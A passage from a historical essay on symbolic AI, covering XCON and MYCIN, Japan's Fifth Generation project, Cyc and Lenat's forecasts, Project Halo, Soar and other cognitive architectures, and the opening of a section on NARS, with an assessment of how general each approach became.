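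XCON's rule base kept growing after the program was working, because Digital kept releasing new products that could require new rules or changes to old ones. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had reached 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. By then Digital was rewriting the program in a new language to keep it maintainable.

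### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is only as good as its rules, and getting rules out of experts is slow, partly because experts cannot simply recite what they know. Researchers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. McDermott showed experts a faulty configuration and asked what was wrong with it. The answer usually brought out several other rules that nobody had thought to mention, and then he repeated the process.

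Certainty factors caused further problems. Heckerman points out that doctors are most comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom, but MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, so the experts had to estimate in the less natural direction. New rules could also interfere with old ones, although the builders had hoped to keep each rule independent. In a 1976 exchange of messages reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the system's performance.

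### Brittleness

Expert systems also tended to fail suddenly at the edge of their subject, a weakness known as brittleness. A human specialist usually notices when a case is outside her field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that the knowledge in systems like MYCIN often came with no statement of its limits, so the program could not detect such cases.

McCarthy wrote in 1984 that if a doctor entered into MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of fluid loss long before. MYCIN's builders had relied on doctors knowing to replace the fluids. Adding medical rules would fix this case but not other gaps like it, so Douglas Lenat proposed Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge, as a general solution.

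### One engine for many narrow systems

MYCIN's builders made a more general system, EMYCIN, by removing the medical rules and keeping the inference engine. Adding new rules produced systems for advising on lung tests, engineering analysis or tax.

In all of these jobs, though, EMYCIN took a fixed set of data, weighed the evidence and chose from a list of possible conclusions. It was poorly suited to planning or construction, and even MYCIN needed specially written procedures to choose drug combinations. *Major Lessons* compares EMYCIN with earlier attempts at a general problem solver, but adds that EMYCIN's builders meant its generality to be "strongly bounded".

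Expert systems therefore passed two of the four tests and failed the other two. They were competent, and outsiders either tested them properly or paid to use them, which was not true of most symbolic systems of the period. But each one did a single job, and a new job required months of work by people who understood both the rules and the field. Expert systems thus failed on breadth and on learning without a programmer, and a faster or cleverer inference engine would not have fixed that.

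### The collapse of the market

Some researchers were nervous while business was still booming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years.

The market fell in the late 1980s. Many firms had developed their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers specialised for Lisp, the main AI programming language. By about 1987, ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less money, and the makers of Lisp machines lost most of their customers. Companies that sold expert-system tools shrank as buyers discovered how much upkeep the rules needed. Of these two separate problems, only the upkeep had much to do with symbolic AI as a method.

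### The Fifth Generation project

The largest public investment in logic-based AI was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. The ministry set up a research centre for it in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under Kazuhiro Fuchi. The project aimed to build a computer for processing knowledge rather than numbers. Early plans included machine translation, understanding of speech and pictures, and expert advice. Over ten years the government spent a little more than ¥50 billion, or over $400 million by the *New York Times*'s count.

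ICOT based everything on logic programming. In a logic programming language such as Prolog, a program consists of facts and rules much like the ones about Dallas and Austin, and running it means searching for a proof. The engineers therefore measured speed in logical inferences per second. Existing Prolog systems managed some tens of thousands. The engineers aimed for between 100 million and a billion, and planned to reach that by having many processors work on a problem at once.

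ICOT built parallel computers designed to run logic programs. The largest had 512 processors, with its own operating system and a parallel logic language called KL1. ICOT's researchers also wrote an experimental program for legal reasoning and a theorem prover, which they used to settle some open problems in algebra. But there was no market for the machines, and the project never produced the translator or the general-purpose adviser described in its early plans.

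Assessments of the project differed mainly in which goals they counted. Fuchi said that outsiders had exaggerated the aims from the start, and that ICOT had developed the parallel inference technology it set out to develop. In June 1992, Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software free to anyone. A US panel under Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, reported in 1993 that ICOT had dropped much of the early work on large knowledge bases and language understanding, or made it secondary to parallel computing.

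The bet on specialized hardware clearly failed. Like the Lisp machines, ICOT's computers had to compete with general-purpose processors that improved every year and sold in far greater numbers. ICOT's follow-up project moved KL1 onto standard Unix computers.

This is much weaker evidence about whether logic could lead to general intelligence. If the Feigenbaum panel was right, ICOT spent most of its effort on running inferences faster and relatively little on finding out what a general system would need to know. Speed was unlikely to be enough, because faster hardware helps only a little against the combinatorial explosion, and a faster machine still has only the rules people have written for it.

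## Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give every program the everyday knowledge that MYCIN and similar expert systems had lacked. For nearly forty years his staff wrote common sense as logical statements, mostly by hand, which makes Cyc the largest direct test of McCarthy's 1958 proposal. In *Cyc*, a long history of the project by an outsider, Liu (2025) estimates that it produced about 30 million assertions and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that Cyc failed to become a general intelligence.

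### AM and EURISKO

Lenat designed his earlier programs to make discoveries. AM (Automated Mathematician), his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. It kept a list of tasks, scored each one, and always carried out the highest-scoring one. One heuristic was to generalise any concept with very few examples, since a slightly looser version might be more interesting. AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), although it was Lenat who recognised and named them.

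AM eventually turned to trivial arithmetic and stopped finding anything worth doing. According to Liu, Lenat's explanation was that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The number of discoveries therefore couldn't grow far beyond the number of heuristics, and AM couldn't write new heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published description was too vague to show that the heuristics had produced the discoveries. Lenat conceded that he should have supplied the code. He also realised that AM had benefited from a lucky fit between mathematics and Lisp, the language he wrote it in. A small change to the Lisp expression for a mathematical function often gives another sensible function, but a similar change to the expression for a heuristic usually gives nonsense.

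Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could write new heuristics in a language he designed for the purpose. It became famous for a 1981 tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, in which players designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Lenat brought 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, and he won. He won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. But every morning Lenat had gone through the night's output, deleted bad heuristics and added some of his own, and he credited 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to the program. The 1981 runner-up had designed a similar fleet without EURISKO.

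EURISKO also eventually stalled, because it had a limited number of heuristics for producing heuristics. Lenat concluded that people avoid getting stuck by drawing analogies from a huge stock of ordinary knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an enemy to encircle. He also held that people and programs can learn only at the fringe of what they already know. If so, somebody would have to enter the first few million pieces of knowledge into Cyc by hand. He expected that once Cyc contained enough, it would learn by reading, and after that by running its own experiments.

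### Assertions and contexts

Cyc began at an American research consortium set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The first plan was to encode encyclopedia articles. The staff soon noticed that an encyclopedia leaves out what a program most needs, because every reader already knows it, so they switched to writing down that background knowledge.

They wrote in a logical language of their own, CycL. A rule about Canada looks like this:

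```
(#$implies
  (#$isa ?X #$CanadianProvince)
  (#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?X))
```

It states that anything that is a Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada.

CycL uses nonmonotonic reasoning to allow for exceptions. An assertion can be marked as true or false, either by default or without exception.

Every assertion also belongs to a context, called a microtheory. "Ronald Reagan is president" holds in the context of the United States in 1985 but not in the context of France or of 1995. Cyc needs to be consistent only within each context, so it can hold contradictory statements, such as the doctrines of two religions. By 2010 there were over 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in a hierarchy, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged.

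### Did Wellington outlive Napoleon?

Early on, Lenat picked two sentences that Cyc would one day have to understand: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Suppose a user then asks whether Wellington outlived Napoleon. Neither sentence mentions it, but a few rules, given here in simplified English, are enough:

- Rule 1: if a person feels something at time *t*, that person is alive at *t*.
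- Rule 2: if an event saddens a person at *t*, that person has learned of the event by *t*.
- Rule 3: people learn of an event only after it has happened.
- Rule 4: if *A* is alive at some time after *B*'s death, *A* outlived *B*.

The engine can work backwards from the question:

1. By Rule 4, it needs a time after Napoleon's death at which Wellington was alive.
2. Napoleon's death saddened Wellington at some time *t*, so by Rule 1 he was alive at *t*.
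3. By Rule 2 he had learned of the death by *t*, and by Rule 3 the death had already happened.
4. Wellington was therefore alive after Napoleon's death, so he outlived him.

Rule 3 holds only by default, since people sometimes grieve over a death they know is coming. Step 2 poses a harder problem because it relies on Napoleon's death being what saddened Wellington, and the second sentence doesn't give a reason for his sadness. Readers infer the reason without noticing, but a program has to work it out before it has any logical statement to reason from.

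### Eleven hundred inference modules

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the main problem as how to search for correct inferences. Cyc's builders made this problem harder by choosing a very expressive logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the reason for this choice with the sentences "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king and they don't share one mother. A logic must be able to express that difference, and also nested beliefs such as what Ukraine hopes the United States believes about Putin's plans. However, a general inference engine for such an expressive language runs far too slowly to be useful. No engine for it can be complete either, so any engine will fail to derive some conclusions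 that follow from the knowledge base.

Cyc's answer was to keep two versions of what it contains. People write and read CycL at one level. At another, the system translates each statement into forms that suit fast, specialised modules. For instance, suppose the knowledge base holds a classification of 10,000 kinds of living thing. To state for every pair that no mouse is a moose, and so on, would take roughly 100 million assertions. One rule can replace them all: two kinds have no members in common unless the classification puts one inside the other. A module written for that rule can then settle such questions by checking positions in the tree, with no general proof at all. (The example also shows why the number of assertions is a poor measure of what a knowledge base covers.)

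Cyc had two such representations with their own engines in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The modules post partial results in a shared workspace for other modules to use. By 2007 the staff had found that Cyc ran faster without the most general engine, and in 2010 they turned it off for good.

When Cyc timed out on a problem, the staff would ask a human expert how she had solved it, then add her shortcuts as new assertions and sometimes as a new module. So a new kind of problem could require new code, which McCarthy had hoped to avoid by using a single general-purpose procedure.

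### Lenat's forecasts

Lenat made specific predictions about when Cyc would start learning for itself, and Liu collects them from papers and interviews.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles in the knowledge base by 1993, for about 150 person-years of work | The staff changed the plan; the project's total reached about 2,000 person-years |
| About 1990 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff | About 1 million assertions in 1995 |
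| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | Staff were still checking new assertions by hand in 2023 |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million, as many as a typical person knows, by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 and 30 million in 2022 |
| 2001 | By 2011, everything that humanity collectively knows; then new experiments | Neither happened |

Around 1990, Lenat expected reading to take over as Cyc's source of knowledge at 10 million assertions, but Cyc passed that number without this happening. A defender could say that Cyc never got the 100 million assertions it needed, though that figure came later. In 2015, with 15 million assertions, Lenat estimated that the groundwork for learning by reading was 95% complete, and the knowledge base has doubled since then. Counts from different decades aren't strictly comparable, since one good rule can replace millions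 of facts. Even so, no threshold that Lenat named in advance proved correct.

In 2016 Douglas Lenat declared Cyc largely finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes him on its "doneness", meaning that most of what remained to add was specific to fields such as finance or oncology.

### Why Cyc did not learn to read

Cyc could translate CycL into stilted but correct English by about 2000. Translating English into CycL is much harder, because English leaves much unstated. Grammar doesn't show that "pen" means different things in "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", so a program has to use the sizes of pens and sheep to tell the meanings apart. Cyc's builders tried a series of methods, from spotting keywords to full grammatical analysis. In 2006 they reported that human reviewers judged about half of one system's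 output sentences correct. At that rate Cyc couldn't read unsupervised, because about half of its additions to the knowledge base would have been wrong.

Liu found only four published examples of English sentences that Cycorp, the company behind Cyc since 1995, had translated into CycL, and all four were simple and unambiguous. Lenat's last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus, still described staff checking each new axiom by hand before it went into Cyc.

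Liu sees something close to a contradiction in Lenat's position. Lenat had always argued that understanding English takes common sense, that neural networks have none, and that Cyc had most of what it needed. By that reasoning, Cyc should have been good at reading and neural networks bad at it. Yet by 2023 Lenat and Marcus thought ChatGPT often handled English better than Cyc, and they hoped language models could do the translating. One can defend the later position by treating translation and reasoning as separate skills that need different kinds of systems, but this gives up the original theory that enough hand-written knowledge would by itself lead to reading.

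### Customers

Cycorp sold its system, and Lenat said in 2005 that about half the company's revenue since 1996 had come from US government agencies. The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, held over 200,000 assertions about more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in plain English, and Cyc displayed fragments of CycL that might match it. The analyst clicked on the right ones, and Cyc then searched for an answer and showed its reasoning. Intelligence specialists with a little training could also add facts through a form, at up to 100 an hour.

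The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc from 2007 to find patients for studies. Doctors could ask for, say, patients with bacteria after a pericardial window (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and MIT Technology Review reported that the system was meant to explain step by step why it picked each patient. Lenat later said that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. If those figures are right, they are the best evidence that Cyc's existing knowledge saved work. But they come from Cycorp, and nobody has published a comparison with a system built for the clinic without that knowledge.

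Liu lists other customers, including Goldman Sachs and several unnamed banks and industrial firms, and argues that every known commercial use involved ordinary expert-system or database work of the kind Oracle or IBM also sells. Someone from Cycorp more or less agreed at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, calling the company "the last surviving large expert system company". Liu also repeats, as unverified, anonymous accounts from former employees that hand-built algorithms, rather than common-sense reasoning, produced much of what clients saw.

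Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc and that even examples of its common-sense reasoning were scarce. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the system dealt with common sense.

### The chemistry examination

Liu also claims that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. This is too strong, because Cycorp took part in an unusually careful public test. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. *Project Halo Update* describes the first step, in which AI experts encoded 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a course American students take for university credit, and built systems to answer questions on it.

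Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) entered. They had four months to encode the pages. Vulcan then locked the systems away on identical servers and released 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations contained no hints. Three chemistry professors graded every answer separately for correctness and for the quality of its explanation.

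All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the graders' total scores for correctness were above 40%, or about a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp.

| | Cycorp | Ontoprise | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Parts of Cyc | Nothing | Library of general concepts |
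| Multiple-choice answers correct | Just over 50% | About 70% | About 70% |
| Time for the examination | Over 12 hours | About 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Time after later improvements | About 27 hours | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |

Cycorp's system had a knowledge base about a hundred times the size of either rival's, but its team could not show that the extra knowledge helped. There were mitigating factors. Cycorp lost marks on multiple-choice questions because it used a tactic that sometimes gave several letters instead of one, and it was slightly ahead on questions that required worked answers. SRI also had professional chemists on its team, while Cycorp did not, and textbook chemistry requires less common sense than most subjects.

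The result still bears on one of Lenat's main claims, that a large store of general knowledge makes each new subject easier to add. Ontoprise started with no such knowledge and finished ahead of Cycorp in the same four months. All three teams spent roughly $10,000 per page. The free-form questions should have suited Cyc best because they drew a little more on common sense, but SRI clearly won that section.

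There were also questions that none of the systems could answer. One asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of HNO₃. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in each molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The systems contained the relevant knowledge but had no method for comparing two things and describing how they differ. Vulcan designed its next system, AURA, so that experts in physics, chemistry and biology could write the knowledge base themselves, without knowledge engineers.

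Liu's argument is stronger on standard tests of language. Lenat often cited Winograd schemas as a test of real understanding. In one, a council refuses demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the reader must decide who "they" are. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the answer. Liu found no published score for Cyc on these schemas.

### Reasoning that people can audit

The strongest argument for Cyc is that people can trace and correct its reasoning. Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and the first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the system reaches basic facts, and to find out where each fact came from. Cyc can do this because it reaches its answers through a chain of explicit steps. If a step uses a false assertion, a person can find and correct that assertion, and every later answer that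 depends on it will change.

Lenat and Marcus contrast this with ChatGPT, which told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so such errors are now weak evidence against them. The point about auditing still holds, because even a model that answers correctly has no list of the facts it used, and the explanation it writes may not match the computation that produced the answer.

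But Project Halo showed that a complete record isn't necessarily a useful explanation. Cyc justified every answer it got right, and the graders rarely found mistakes in the justifications. However, they found them harder to follow than those of the other two systems, because Cyc buried the important chemistry under trivial steps. Some justifications ran to more than 16 pages, which a patient auditor could work through but a busy doctor probably would not.

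Lenat and Marcus thought that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a logical approach like Cyc's with language models.

### Cyc after Lenat

Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, in 2017, and the version for researchers disappeared around 2019, so outsiders can no longer examine any part of the system without becoming customers. Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp was still advertising its software in 2025, but it did not reply when Liu wrote to ask who ran the company, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had tried it on standard tests.

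Cyc was broader than the expert systems before it, since one knowledge base served heart surgery, terrorism and school arithmetic. It worked well enough that customers paid for it and it earned a middling grade on a chemistry exam. The only outside tests were that exam and some private evaluations that nobody published. Cyc fell furthest short of its main goal, which was to learn without a programmer. A trained analyst could add facts to a subject that Cycorp had already set up, but a new subject needed Cycorp's own specialists and sometimes new inference code.

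It is debatable how much of this to blame on logic, because one secretive company did nearly all the work and other researchers had little chance to improve it. Vinay Chaudhri and many co-authors argued in 2025 that AI still needs a shared knowledge resource, and proposed that the research community build a new one together. Wider participation could fix the secrecy and spread the labour, but it would not remove the difficulty of translating English into logic, where Cyc's plan stalled.

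## Soar and other cognitive architectures

Lenat bet that a general system mainly needs knowledge. Researchers who build cognitive architectures start instead with a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking, so that they can move the system to a new task by adding knowledge, without changing the program. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s.

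Like GPS, Soar solves problems by applying operators to states, but it isn't tied to means-ends analysis. Early experiments showed that many standard search methods emerge from the knowledge a programmer gives Soar.

### The decision cycle

Soar represents the current situation in working memory as a network of small statements, each with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "small jug, contents, 3 litres". *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that working memory can hold any number of these statements, as long as each connects to the current state. Soar stores its knowledge of how to do things as if-then rules in a separate long-term memory. Newer versions also have a memory for facts and one for past episodes.

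Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, illustrate the decision cycle with the water-jug puzzle, which GPS had also handled. The task is to measure out 1 litre with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug that have no markings. Soar repeats five phases:

1. **Input.** New information enters working memory. At the start, both jugs are empty and the target is 1 litre.
2. **Propose.** All the rules that match the situation fire at once. Some propose operators, such as filling the small jug. Others add preferences, for example that filling is better than emptying.
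3. **Select.** A fixed procedure compares the preferences and picks one operator.
4. **Apply.** More rules carry out the operator by changing working memory, so the small jug now contains 3 litres.
5. **Output.** Soar sends any commands to the outside world, such as a robot arm, and the cycle starts again.

The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and pour until the large one is full. That leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

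### From an impasse to a new rule

Sometimes the preferences don't single out an operator, which Soar's designers call an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists the causes as a tie, a conflict between preferences, a rejection, or the lack of any candidate. An impasse also occurs if Soar has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out. In each case Soar creates a substate, a temporary workspace for resolving the impasse, and runs the same decision cycle inside it. A substate can also reach an impasse, which creates another substate below it.

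Suppose that each jug contains 3 litres, and that Soar has rules for the possible moves but none for choosing between them.

1. Rules propose four operators: fill the large jug, empty the large jug, empty the small jug, or pour from the small jug into the large one. No preference separates them, so there is a tie.
2. Soar creates a substate in which the goal is to choose.
3. General look-ahead rules, which a programmer has supplied, try the operators on an imaginary copy of the jugs. Emptying the small jug only brings back an earlier position. Pouring adds 2 litres to the large jug and leaves 1 litre in the small one, which is the target.
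4. The substate returns a preference for pouring. This breaks the tie, so Soar discards the substate and pours.
5. Soar traces the preference back to the facts in the original state that it depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action.

The last step is chunking, which creates a new rule that in English would be roughly: "If the target is 1 litre, a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug each contain 3 litres, and pouring from the smaller into the larger is a candidate, prefer it." The next time this situation comes up, the rule fires in the propose phase and there is no impasse. If working memory also recorded the number of moves made, the rule would not include it, because the trial never used that fact. The rule therefore also applies in situations that differ only in such details.

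Chunking can save a lot of work, but in this example it adds no knowledge that Soar's existing rules didn't already imply. If nobody had written a rule for what pouring does, Soar could not have derived it in the substate. Soar can also learn by reinforcement, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward, but somebody still has to define the operators, and a really new subject requires knowledge from outside the system.

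### ACT-R and human timing

ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, also uses if-then rules, but its main purpose is to reproduce how people think, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. It does this partly by attaching a number, called activation, to each fact in memory. As *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* explains, activation determines whether ACT-R can retrieve a fact and how long retrieval takes.

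ACT-R's standard equation for a fact's base activation adds up *t*^(−0.5) for every past use, where *t* is the number of seconds since that use, and takes the logarithm of the sum. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−*A*), where *A* is the activation. For a fact used only once, retrieval time therefore grows with the square root of *t*, so ACT-R retrieves a fact used 4 seconds ago five times as fast as one used 100 seconds ago. ACT-R also adds random noise, which makes some retrievals fail or return the wrong fact.

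An ACT-R model succeeds if its response times and errors match those of human subjects. Such a match can be good evidence for a theory of memory, but it doesn't show that the system can do many things. For example, a model that makes the same subtraction mistakes as children may be excellent psychology even if it can only do subtraction.

### TacAir-Soar

Researchers have built more than a hundred systems in Soar, most of them for puzzles and toy tasks. The best evidence that Soar works on something larger is TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program could carry out most of the US military's fixed-wing missions, coordinate with people and other simulated forces, and accept new orders in flight.

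TacAir-Soar's largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a military training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. It flew every US fixed-wing aircraft, on more than 700 flights. By 1999 it was also in use at a naval air station and an Air Force laboratory.

TacAir-Soar had over 5,000 rules, which researchers at the University of Michigan had been writing since 1992 using tactics supplied by military experts. Expert systems had run into the same knowledge acquisition bottleneck a decade earlier. *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* presents Observo-Soar, a program meant to avoid this bottleneck by generating its own task knowledge from observations of an expert performing the task.

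TacAir-Soar clearly passes the tests of competence and outside use, in a job that lasted for hours and kept changing. It was broader than MYCIN or XCON because it combined planning, communication and quick reactions. But all of its tasks belonged to one occupation, and the simulator supplied aircraft positions and radar contacts as data, so the program didn't need vision. Even flying helicopters required a separate system, RWA-Soar, which a group at the University of Southern California developed.

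### Eighty-four architectures

Soar is a single project, and some other architecture may have done better. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) provides the widest check on this. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that about 300 architectures existed, and collected 195 of them from surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar. They kept the 84 that had an implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application. They also required mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, though they relaxed some conditions for the newest projects. The 84 include symbolic, neural and hybrid systems, and most of those begun after 2000 are hybrids.

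The two researchers then searched the publications for projects that used these architectures and found more than 900. Over a third were replications of psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. The rest included games, language processing, computer vision, virtual characters, and models of how operators such as pilots perform. Many of these projects were practical only in a loose sense. Only one architecture, RCS, had industrial uses in robotics, including crane operation and a stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service.

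Only 7 of the 84 architectures had any creative ability, such as improvising music, and almost half had no vision at all. Few could hold a natural conversation, and those that could talk were usually limited to a narrow subject. So few could work with numbers that Kotseruba and Tsotsos left that ability out of their analysis. They concluded that no system came close to covering even the limited set of abilities they had examined.

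These counts probably overstate what the architectures can do. The survey counts an architecture as having an ability if any project built on it showed that ability, because the publications often don't make clear whether the ability came from the architecture or from code written for that project. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn against using their charts to rank architectures. The survey is also ten years old, so it is of little use for judging the latest hybrids.

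### One architecture, many agents

The survey's most important finding for generality is that most architectures could not carry knowledge or skills from one task to the next. Researchers usually demonstrated each new task with a separate model, knowledge base, or set of parameters.

Soar has flown simulated aircraft, controlled robot arms and played Liar's Dice, but no single Soar agent has done all three, so a long list of applications can give the wrong impression. The architecture is general in roughly the way a programming language is, in that people can use it to write many different programs. Some of an agent's abilities may not come from the architecture. Rosie, an agent written in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, which Soar itself doesn't include.

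A defender of Soar could reply that the theory predicts this, because the architecture is supposed to stay fixed while knowledge varies, and nobody has yet given one agent enough knowledge for many tasks. Soar agents have also shown some transfer between related games, including tic-tac-toe and the Eight Puzzle. That explains the record, but the defender is conceding that the general agent doesn't exist yet. The defender also has to assume, since nobody can know without trying it, that thousands of rules for flying and thousands for cooking would work together in one memory without conflicting or slowing each other down.

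Kotseruba and Tsotsos found exceptions, such as the Semantic Pointer Architecture, which could perform eight unrelated tasks without a reset or a change of parameters. It models thinking with simulated neurons, so it offers little support for approaches based on explicit symbols.

### Language models that write Soar's rules

If the main shortage is knowledge, large language models are an obvious source. Yuan and colleagues tested whether these models could write Soar's rules from a description in ordinary English. The test used 100 water-jug problems, 20 of them with three jugs instead of two.

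In the full system, one language model writes rules using Soar documentation and earlier examples, and Soar runs them. A second language model reads the record of the run and suggests corrections, and the process repeats. The system saves the best rules as examples for later attempts. Any run longer than 500,000 decision cycles counted as a failure.

| Source of the rules | Problems solved, out of 100 | Average cycles when solved |
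|---|---|---|
| Basic rules written by hand | 84 | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no example | 0 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55 | 20,344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full system | 86 | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, no example | 0 | none |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66 | 20,670 |
| Qwen-Max, full system | 91 | 16 |

The language models failed completely without an example. Their only example was the hand-written set of rules, which solved 84 problems by itself, so at first the models were making working rules worse. Most of the improvement came from running the rules and correcting them. Removing the second model lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, and removing the basic documentation lowered it by 17.

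The drop from 27,019 cycles to about 15 is less impressive than it looks. Jugs of 7 and 9 litres allow at most 8 × 10 = 80 combinations of whole litres, so a program that takes tens of thousands of cycles is mostly revisiting the same combinations. For one such problem, the language model's improved rules avoided positions that Soar had already visited and preferred any move that immediately reached the target. A competent Soar programmer would have included these standard techniques, and Yuan and colleagues describe their hand-written rules as non-optimised.

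The choice of puzzle also made the job easier, because water jugs are a standard example in Soar's tutorials and the system's library contained pieces of rules for them. The experiment shows that language models can write some of the rules when Soar can check the result, but not that they could have written TacAir-Soar, because good tactics are much harder to verify than the solution to a water-jug puzzle.

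### Language models that answer impasses

Soar can also query a language model when it gets stuck. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommendation system that works this way. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, first wrote about 500 rules for each subject. When Soar then reached an impasse, a conversion program turned the contents of working memory into a question for the model.

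In one case, Soar had several science-fiction films to recommend and no reason to prefer any of them. The model inferred from the user's viewing history that the user liked cyberpunk, and chose *Blade Runner 2049*. The conversion program split this answer into conditions and an action, and chunking produced a general rule to propose any candidate film in a genre the user prefers. Unlike the rule about the jugs, this one contains knowledge that Soar could not have worked out itself. But it is rather crude, since two cyberpunk films on the list would produce another tie.

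Hu and colleagues tested the system on film ratings from MovieLens and Amazon and on Yelp reviews of local businesses. The scores below are hit rates, which measure how often the top ten recommendations included the item a user chose.

| System | MovieLens | Amazon films | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar with about 20 hand-written rules | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.290 | 0.320 | 0.205 |
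| Soar and DeepSeek-V3 together | 0.312 | 0.340 | 0.225 |

Performance fell nearly to the level of the language model alone when the experimenters turned chunking off, and fell drastically when they removed the 500 starting rules. The full system consulted the language model less often as it learned more rules.

Soar added only about two percentage points to what DeepSeek-V3 could do without it, so the large jump from the first row to the last is weak evidence that Soar's architecture was sound and lacked only knowledge. The jump also starts from a very weak version of Soar, with 20 rules and no learning. Soar's stronger contribution may be a readable record of the rules behind each recommendation. However, some of those rules rest on the language model's guess about what a user likes, which Soar cannot check.

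## NARS, OpenCog Hyperon and approximations of AIXI

When Soar reaches an impasse, it searches for more knowledge, and it gets stuck if nobody has supplied any. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, designed his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the assumption that a general system will always be short of knowledge, time and memory. NARS is one of several designs aimed expressly at artificial general intelligence (AGI), along with Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon and Marcus Hutter's AIXI.

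### How NARS weighs evidence

In classical logic, whatever follows from true premises is true and stays true. NARS treats every belief as uncertain and open to revision, and gives each one two numbers. If *w* is the total amount of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ is the part that supports it, then:

- frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*
- confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

The constant *k* is usually 1. Confidence is then the current amount of evidence divided by the total after one more observation. It measures how stable the frequency is against new evidence, not the probability that the statement is true.

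Suppose the system has observed four birds, three of which fly. "Birds fly" gets a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. It has also observed nine robins, all of them birds, so "robins are birds" gets a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 9/10 = 0.9. Deduction combines the two beliefs into "robins fly":

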